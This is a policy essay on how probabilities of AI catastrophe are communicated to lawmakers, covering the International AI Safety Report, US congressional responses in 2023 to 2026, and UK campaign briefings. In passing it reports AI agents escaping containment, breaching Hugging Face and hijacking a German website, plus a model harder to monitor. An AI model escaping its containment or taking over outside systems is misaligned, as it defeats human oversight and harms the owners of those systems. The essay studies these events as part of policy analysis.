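After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments set up a regular scientific review of AI's abilities and risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the review and leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviews the text, along with senior advisers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The writers keep full control of the content and don't recommend specific policies.

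Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were both senior advisers. All three could probably accept the section on loss of control, whether or not they influenced its wording. The section gives no probability. It says expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly": some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they would be. It traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

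The report does use some probabilities. Its chapter on AI's abilities cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up so much that six years' worth would happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The report therefore uses numbers for AI progress but describes the risk of catastrophe in words, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

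Leaving out the probability protects the report from headlines about a figure that nobody can defend. But "some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters, and a minister can't tell which. The wording also goes out of date quickly. The report relies on evidence from before December 2025 and concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) mentions that an OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A minister reading the report afterwards would reasonably want to know whether its conclusion still held, even though the incident was not the irreversible loss of control the report describes.

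The writers could have added the persuasion tournament's two medians, with the date, the exact question and a warning about their reliability. That would have shown a minister how much informed people disagree, without the writers endorsing either number.

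## What has happened when people gave politicians a probability of AI catastrophe?

American politicians have asked for people's p(doom), or heard one in public, several times since 2023. The figures drew attention each time, but none has clearly changed a law. The biggest reaction came in September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress called for action after three Anthropic researchers said that AI could kill everyone. Only one of the three gave a probability, and their posts came during a run of security incidents and two months before an election.

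### Schumer asks the room

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on the long-term risks of AI, the eighth in a series he ran with two Republican senators and another Democrat. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists fifteen guests, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's head of preparedness Aleksander Madry, computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

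In his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer said he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and that the goal was not to cause panic. The text doesn't mention p(doom), but according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, people in the room said he began by asking every participant for theirs. One participant called it "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't state his own number.

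The participants who talked to Axios described the question but didn't say who gave which answer, much as a non-attribution rule would require. This protected the people who gave a number, but the public learned only that the experts disagreed. It also isn't clear that the experts were all thinking of the same event.

Schumer told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Todd Young, one of the Republican organisers, said it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but there were many gradations in between. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. Young was asking for something like the scales that intelligence agencies and climate scientists already use.

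The guests' written statements are public, and three of them show how differently people can describe the same risk without giving a p(doom).

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, told senators that extinction was the "most likely outcome" if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want. He thought solving it might take generations. This claim is conditional, so it isn't an estimate of how likely extinction is overall. Somebody could agree with him and still have a low p(doom) if they expect governments to stop developers in time.

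Yoshua Bengio was more guarded in his *Written Statement* (2023), writing that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory. But he said all the academic work he knew of suggested that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned against "grandiose, uncertain claims". Omaar (2023) compared fears of superhuman AI to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison shows that frightening predictions about science can be wrong. It is weaker evidence that the fears about AI are wrong, because physicists could check the black-hole fear against a well-tested theory, and no such theory exists for superhuman AI. Omaar also conceded that policymakers can't know which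 experts are right and have to deal with the possible risks anyway.

All three made recommendations that depended on the probability to different degrees. Omaar proposed an institute that would develop tests for human-level AI and plan what to do if someone built it. The institute would be cheap enough to justify even if the risk were tiny. Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to prove them safe before fully training and deploying them, as drug companies must do with new medicines. This would cost companies much more, but a senator could support it whether they thought the risk was 1% or 20%. Bourgon wanted an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. A senator who thought the risk was 0.4% would probably find that excessive, so Bourgon's case depended most on a high probability,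 which he expressed in words rather than as a number.

Little legislation followed. Mike Rounds, the other Republican organiser, said the group was considering "five or six" bills but wouldn't name them, and Schumer planned for committees to start writing laws in early 2024. Nearly three years later, in September 2026, an Axios reporter described federal lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

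### Amodei gives a figure

On stage at a conference in Washington in September 2025, Axios' chief executive asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, and then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* put the 25% in its headline.

Amodei had given this figure before, and it is unclear which outcomes it covers. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive. His two figures add up to 100%, so they exclude a future that goes moderately well.

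Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had answered a similar question on a podcast earlier that year without giving a number. He said he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", so it is hard to say which of the two men was more worried.

Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, told a Washington audience that there was a one-in-four chance of disaster, but his remark drew no reaction comparable to the one in 2026.

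### Three researchers at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

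Two senior researchers still at Anthropic agreed with him that night, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years.

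The three researchers made different claims, though news stories often treated their posts as a single warning. The table lists their claims alongside the earlier ones.

| Speaker | Outcome | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgon (2023) | Human extinction | No date | "Most likely", if superhuman AI comes before alignment |
| Bengio (2023) | Catastrophic outcomes | No date | "A distinct possibility" |
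| Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Coxon (2026) | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks (2026) | Extinction or similarly bad | Next few years | "Could" |

Only Hubinger's claim has an event, a deadline and a probability, so it comes closest to what a forecaster would want. But it gives only a lower limit, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both write "more than 10%". Coxon reported what he thought other people believed, which a reader can't check without asking them, and didn't give a probability of his own.

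Coxon also complained that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Marks partly supported this by adding that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If they are right, politicians who relied on the companies' official statements had been hearing a milder view than the staff held.

The posts spread widely. Coxon's passed 150 million views within days, according to a Bloomberg figure that Constantin (2026) quotes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Tom's Hardware put Hubinger's number in a headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and joked beneath it that this was slightly less than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs.

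Critics suspected a sales pitch, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. That is a fair suspicion about a company that was planning to sell shares to the public, but it does not apply well to Coxon. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. The suspicion applies more easily to Hubinger and Marks, who were still employees, although saying "we do not yet have a plan" would be an unusual way to promote a company.

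### How Washington reacted

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by the end of that week dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, promoted a bill he had already written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

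Some of the lawmakers who wanted action were still wary. Moran said that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking. On a daytime television show, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

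The leaders who controlled the timetable did very little. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. He told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation" and talked of a "partnership" with AI companies, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

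The administration rejected the warning. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". President Trump said on the Thursday that he had no such concerns, and the following Monday he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", comparing it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The comparison gave his supporters a partisan reason to disbelieve the warning.

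On 16 September Sanders held a private, bipartisan briefing for senators. He had invited Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated one of the summer's AI hacking incidents. They were due to speak for an hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

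Tegmark said afterwards, in an interview for Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026), that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He was describing the success of his own campaign, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. Because the briefing was private, it is also hard to connect what the speakers told the senators with what any senator did next.

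The clearest sign that extreme warnings can backfire came from a House Democrat who spoke to Solender anonymously. The Democrat, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who came to them with "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility.

People in policy often warn researchers about this reaction, but this is one lawmaker's opinion of Coxon, who had given no percentage. The lawmaker seems to have objected to the size and nearness of the predicted disaster, and leaving out a number did not prevent that. Although Coxon lost credibility with this lawmaker, the lawmaker admitted that Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported the select committee, one of the proposals Coxon's post had prompted, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff study the subject in depth when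 a panel could do it for them.

### The proposals by December

The bill with the best prospects stalled within three weeks. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had been negotiating it in the Senate Commerce Committee. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI was the most supportive. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would end with the industry regulating itself.

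So the company whose researchers had warned of the risk was sceptical of the main attempt to address it. These positions are consistent, because somebody who believes in a 10% risk of extinction has good reason to dislike a weak law that blocks stronger ones. But agreeing about the danger does little to settle which policies people will support.

On 29 September Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated by that". The same day, Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, joined the senators calling for a select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

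Democrats also released two plans on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. One was a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The other was a framework from the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat for "catastrophic" risks.

In November the Democrats won both chambers, which they will control from 3 January 2027, and AI became an issue in their leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he suggests a select committee, outside evaluation of models, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He cites experts' warnings that a catastrophic incident is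 becoming more likely in the short term, but gives no probability. He also mentions energy bills, farmers' water and young people's jobs.

Van Hollen replied within days, promising mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, liability for the harm their products cause, and a bipartisan committee from both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer, who had asked a room of experts for their p(doom) three years earlier, was now competing with him to regulate AI first.

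By early December the select committee had the widest support of any proposal, but the Democrats were still discussing what to do once they took over. None of the September proposals appears to have become law. The Democrats' majority won't be enough to pass most bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate, where Hickenlooper expected the party to hold at most 56 seats. A bill also needs the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override his veto.

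### Why the number's effect is hard to isolate

The posts almost certainly set off the calls for action that week. Luna asked for her special session the day after Coxon resigned, and lawmakers mentioned the warnings. It is much harder to say whether Hubinger's 10% added anything, or how much Congress would have done if nobody at Anthropic had spoken.

Lawmakers had reasons to worry about AI before Coxon's post. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July. On 4 September, four days before the post, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026), published in Transformer the same day, also reported that OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessors. It mentioned that Sanders and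 Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence, so Coxon can't have prompted it, though he probably brought it more attention.

A few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, warned that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. Lawmakers who responded on 9 September may have been reacting to all of this.

Some of them said what had persuaded them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test AI systems. They said that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what the systems could do. Van Hollen also pointed to hacking and disruption. Politicians may cite an incident even when a forecast persuaded them, because an incident is easier to defend to voters. But they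 can also use an incident to answer the objection that the danger is hypothetical, which they can't do with a probability.

The election gave Democrats a further reason to speak up. They were in the minority and the Republican leaders were doing nothing, as several Democrats pointed out. Joe Morelle, a House Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed". A party can promise action on almost anything when it doesn't yet control the timetable, so the calls in September don't show much about the effect of a forecast. The plans in November don't either, because they came from people competing for their colleagues' votes.

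Amodei's remark is the closest comparison. His figure was more than twice Hubinger's lower limit, and he was much better known, yet Congress didn't respond in anything like the same way. This suggests that a number alone isn't enough to make politicians act. Hubinger's figure may still have helped in 2026, when a researcher had given up money to issue a warning and agents had already broken out of their tests. "More than 10%" may have made the warning more credible, or just easier to repeat.

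### Experiments on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about different kinds of risk.

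Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than extinction throughout. This is evidence against a common complaint, made by critics of the Horizon fellows among others, that extinction warnings draw attention away from problems such as discrimination. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a committee with four working days left has to choose which bill to debate.

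Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk, so their results can't show whether adding a probability helps. In the hostage-rescue experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials were less willing to act when given numbers than when given words. The effect could easily be the opposite for extinction, because "10%" may sound much more alarming than "a distinct possibility". Researchers could test this directly by giving legislative staff the same warning with and without the figure, then asking how credible they found the speaker and what they would recommend to their member.

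## Should one tell lawmakers everything one believes about AI risk?

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and has half an hour with a legislator can talk about that fear or about a risk that is easier to believe, such as terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus. Many people in AI policy choose the more believable risk. Some who share their fears say this is dishonest and doesn't work.

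Advisers don't have to tell lawmakers everything they believe, but they should answer direct questions truthfully and not leave lawmakers with a false idea of how dangerous they think AI is. More than a hundred British legislators have signed a statement that mentions extinction, which is strong evidence, at least for Britain, against the common prediction that raising the subject would end the conversation. There is much less evidence that raising it leads to laws.

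### Lying, misleading and choosing a subject

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 15% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance of an AI-assisted plague. She visits a senator to ask for a law requiring AI companies to test whether their models help people build biological weapons.

Suppose an advocate whose greatest worry is AI takeover meets a senator to support a law on biological weapons. If he asks whether she worries about AI taking over and she says "not really", she is lying. If he asks what worries her most and she says "biological weapons worry me a great deal", her statement is true but misleading, because he will take it as an answer to his question. If she says she has come about biological weapons and nobody asks about anything else, she has only chosen a subject, and the senator correctly learns that she thinks the law is a good idea.

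Her choice of subject can also mislead listeners, depending on what they expect. If a committee asks her to describe the greatest dangers of AI and she talks only about plagues, its members will reasonably conclude that she thinks an AI takeover is a minor risk.

### Is keeping quiet a lie?

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour (2023), who campaign for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), took the strictest position. They call it lying, whatever the intention, when someone hides a belief and can predict that others will believe something false as a result. People in AI safety repeatedly told them that stopping AGI would be good but won't happen, and that anyone who calls for it will lose influence over the modest measures that might happen. These people concluded that it is better to be tactical while avoiding outright lies.

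Their main example was "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. According to Leahy and Alfour, many people publicly praised these policies while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority in their own field, and each person who stayed quiet made it harder for the next to speak.

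If the experts' private beliefs were as described, the harm is real. A politician who hears fifty experts praise a policy, and none call for a halt, will think the experts don't want a halt. He could be wrong about all fifty even though none of them lied to him.

But their definition of lying is too broad. One commenter described someone who takes iron supplements once a week and never mentions it. Other people will predictably assume that this person doesn't take them, but nobody would call the silence a lie. The commenter cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant. Grice's rule excuses silence about supplements, but it doesn't always excuse an adviser's silence when she is discussing the dangers of AI, because a senator would expect her to say so if she thought everyone might die.

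Another commenter argued that people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons aren't lying when they don't add that world peace would be better. The commenter admitted the comparison was imperfect. Everybody knows that disarmament campaigners want peace, but far fewer people know what AI researchers fear.

The same commenter doubted that the people under attack believed what Leahy and Alfour said they did, and offered some rough personal figures:

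| Scenario | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up models in 2024 | 25% |
| Congress creates a good regulator in 2024 that demands safety arguments from companies | 5% |
| Countries jointly stop all AI progress, including in hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these beliefs can sincerely prefer regulation to a presidential pause, since 5% is far below 25%. But they would still mislead a senator if they left the senator thinking that the danger was small. Being open about the risk is therefore separate from endorsing a halt. Another reply made a similar point using climate change. The commenter thought that scientists helped by saying publicly that the risk was real, but that pressuring them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it did harm.

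Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence". He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly. His estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover was already public, which supports his reply.

People who defend choosing what to discuss with lawmakers usually add that they would answer honestly if asked. A commenter offered Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, as a counterexample. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked him what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny said "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and listed measures that would make sense either way, such as independent tests and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this answer was a poor summary of what Matheny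 believed. Someone else thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

Outsiders can't settle whether Matheny's "I don't know" left out something he believed, because that depends on what he thought. Anyone who puts a risk at 20% doesn't know whether it will happen, so "I don't know" is true for almost everybody, and a senator learns very little from it. If Matheny thought the risk was high enough to plan for, he could have said that too and been just as honest about his uncertainty.

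### What selective speakers want to protect

People who avoid mentioning extinction to lawmakers mostly want to protect their credibility. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post spoke to several people in policy jobs while evaluating a grant, and almost all of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". In the commenter's example, enthusiastic amateurs meet congressional staff, propose a licensing scheme, and reveal that they don't know which coalitions matter or what could pass. The staff are polite in the meeting but laugh about it afterwards. When an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with fools.

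This seems to happen, but the staff were laughing at incompetence. They would have laughed just as much at amateurs with a badly prepared bill on biological weapons. The story is a better reason to learn how Congress works before visiting it than to hide a fear of extinction. The commenter had also heard, second-hand, of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious worries about superintelligence. The House Democrat's complaint to Solender about "extreme predictions" is better evidence that voicing such worries can damage someone's standing, though it comes from only one person.

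Modest laws, such as a duty to report serious accidents, are worth having for their own sake, and an adviser can argue for one without mentioning extinction. She isn't deceiving anyone as long as she believes the reasons she gives. But she is lying if she wants the law mainly as a first step towards banning superintelligence and assures a senator that it isn't one.

Credibility can also be a reason for openness. An adviser who talks only about biological weapons this year may find it hard to say next year that AI is going to kill everyone. A senator's staff may also find the adviser's old LessWrong posts and wonder what else she left out.

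The grant evaluator was more troubled by the pressure that policy people put on each other. Choosing one's own subject is a personal decision, but when fifty people press each other to stick to the same subject, their omissions together give a false picture of what the field believes. Some policy people resist this pressure. One who spoke to the commenter wanted a new advocacy group not to coordinate its message with their own organisation, so that lawmakers would hear from people who disagreed.

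### Softened warnings and the veto of SB 1047

An honest speaker may also have practical reasons to be blunt. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that listeners notice when a remedy is far too small for the danger. He thinks legislators find it "fishy" for people to propose annual reports if they really believe that everyone is going to die. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

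Soares also thinks that some politicians are ahead of the people who brief them. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, because superintelligence could wipe everyone out and it could start within three years. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction*, from an online supplement to the book, Soares adds that a response to bioterrorism or deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead lawmakers gradually from one subject to the next.

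Warning of extinction and then asking for very little seems fishy. That objection doesn't apply to an adviser who wants tests for biological weapons because she is worried about biological weapons, since her remedy fits the danger she describes.

Soares is open about how selective his evidence is. He and Yudkowsky asked many people to endorse the book. Famous strangers mostly didn't answer, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined too, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly. That last result supports his opponents, because it suggests that serving politicians still saw a disadvantage in being associated with the subject in 2025, even when they agreed.

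Soares's "courage" doesn't require rudeness or certainty. He is happy for a speaker to tell a senator that they needn't agree. In the comments on his post, someone who rejected the book's thesis suggested plainly stating a milder view, that there is a real danger and society should do more about it. Another commenter felt unable to say that AI development "should stop" because, to someone who puts the risk at 25%, some ways of stopping it would make things worse. If such people were completely candid, they would express many doubts and might sound less alarming than Soares would like.

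Soares's main case study is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill real powers. They didn't, and the legislature weakened it further. By his account, it ended up more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

A friend of Soares's who had helped write the bill concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have survived. Soares concluded that the message had been too weak. He pointed to Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both seemed to be thinking of AI as an ordinary young industry, not as an extinction risk.

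Each of them took the veto as support for what he already believed, and Soares admits that it couldn't decide between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. Call the friend's view F (softer wording helps a bill) and Soares's view S (blunter wording helps). The veto should multiply the odds of F against S by:

P(veto | F) ÷ P(veto | S)

The friend and Soares could both expect the bill to struggle, the friend because it was too blunt and Soares because it was too soft. If each view implied a 60% chance of a veto, the factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the odds do not change. The two views differ only on how other bills, which nobody introduced, would have fared.

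The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't settle the question. A politician who complains about China has probably not absorbed a warning about extinction, but Soares picked the quotations, and neither man had a vote in California. The remarks also don't explain why Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill.

Soares and his friend may also have agreed about the bill's chances of passing but disagreed about its purpose. A sceptic in the discussion asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this might be hindsight.

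The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but still wasn't sure SB 1047 should have been blunter. What people would praise in 2025 is only a rough guide to what would have worked when the drafters were writing the bill.

### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

Some people have tested this by going to see legislators. Akash Wasil, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, describes 50 to 70 meetings he held in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety. He first asked people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff, so their sense of what staff would tolerate can't have come from their own experience. One fairly prominent person told him not to go.

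Wasil introduced his subject as global security risks from advanced AI. He included loss of control in a longer list of threats but rarely made it his main point. He had expected staff to find the idea of extinction absurd, but many found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried about machines like Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

Their concern rarely led to action. Many were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing legislation or helping with someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help advance a bill.

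He said that he would emphasise loss of control more if he did it again, and he later moved further in that direction, partly because he saw more appetite for it. His meetings are good evidence that staff in 2023 would listen to a list of risks that included extinction, but not of what would have happened if he had opened with extinction. He also thought that some people in Washington would lose influence by being completely direct. A commenter who had tried policy work there was surprised that he hadn't mentioned committees or their chairs, who decide which bills advance. The commenter wrote that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet.

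### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, opens with extinction when it talks to lawmakers. Alfour, who came up with the plan, says in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that experts had warned the group that politicians couldn't be told about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and that some of these experts recommended "current issues" instead. He blames a concern for respectability. He argues that policy groups acted as if persuading lawmakers were the hard part, when most lawmakers had never heard of the problem.

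Alfour's "spectre" is the habit of finding something more respectable to do, such as testing models or writing think-tank papers that never mention extinction. He grants that each of these is defensible but thinks that together they left politicians ignorant for a decade. But the same pattern would appear if many people sincerely thought that better tests would do more good than a campaign for a ban. One critic of the post said it was still unclear which would do more good.

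Alfour also argues that if UK AISI's staff care mainly about extinction, the institute was wrong to leave it out of a report on trends. That is a harsh standard for civil servants, because a government publication presents the institute's findings, and few readers would take it as a statement of what its employees fear. His complaint is fairer when he makes it about think tanks, whose analysts publish under their own names.

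*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, is the most detailed account of the briefings. It covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. A little over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At least 80% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for things like help with a speech. One in three agreed to back ControlAI's statement publicly.

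García Martínez avoids claiming on her own authority that AI poses an extinction risk. If she did, she says, the legislator would ask how, and she would have to prove it as an unknown adviser from a campaign group. Instead, she quotes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the big AI companies. One or two legislators, reading down the list, have remarked that even Bill Gates is on it. She then explains why the signatories are worried. If someone objects that chief executives exaggerate to attract investors, she answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same.

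She tells advocates not to conceal a belief that humanity faces extinction, but her method doesn't involve giving a p(doom), and the 2023 statement doesn't contain one. The briefings therefore test whether an adviser should raise the subject openly, but not whether they should state a probability.

The text that legislators sign is also milder than the campaign behind it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives. The signatories themselves say that specialised AI brings benefits, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign this honestly. Even the bluntest campaigners, like any coalition, chose words that a wide range of people could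 accept.

### What a signature is worth

By February 2026 Alfour reported more than 150 briefings and 112 supporters. Some supporters signed without a meeting, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the people briefed were persuaded. lgonza and a co-author (2026) give better numbers in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. They count 125 signatories by 5 May and more than 160 meetings, and say that about 48.5% of legislators who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That comes to roughly 80 people at most, so at least 45 or so must have joined another way, such as by email.

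Critics of Alfour's post replied that signing a statement doesn't mean a lawmaker treats the issue as a priority. One critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories, out of 650 in the House of Commons, and looked up five at random. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The critic found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres for the other four. Another commenter thought that getting a legislator's attention is enough to win support for a vague statement, but that the legislator must be convinced before backing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

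Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction and one on a possible international moratorium. The critic was unimpressed because the Lords debate several subjects every working day and have little power.

Some signatories have since done more. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment, with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order AI systems and data centres to shut down in an emergency, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. He then introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drawn up, though such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who had signed the statement, argued under his own name for a prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI.

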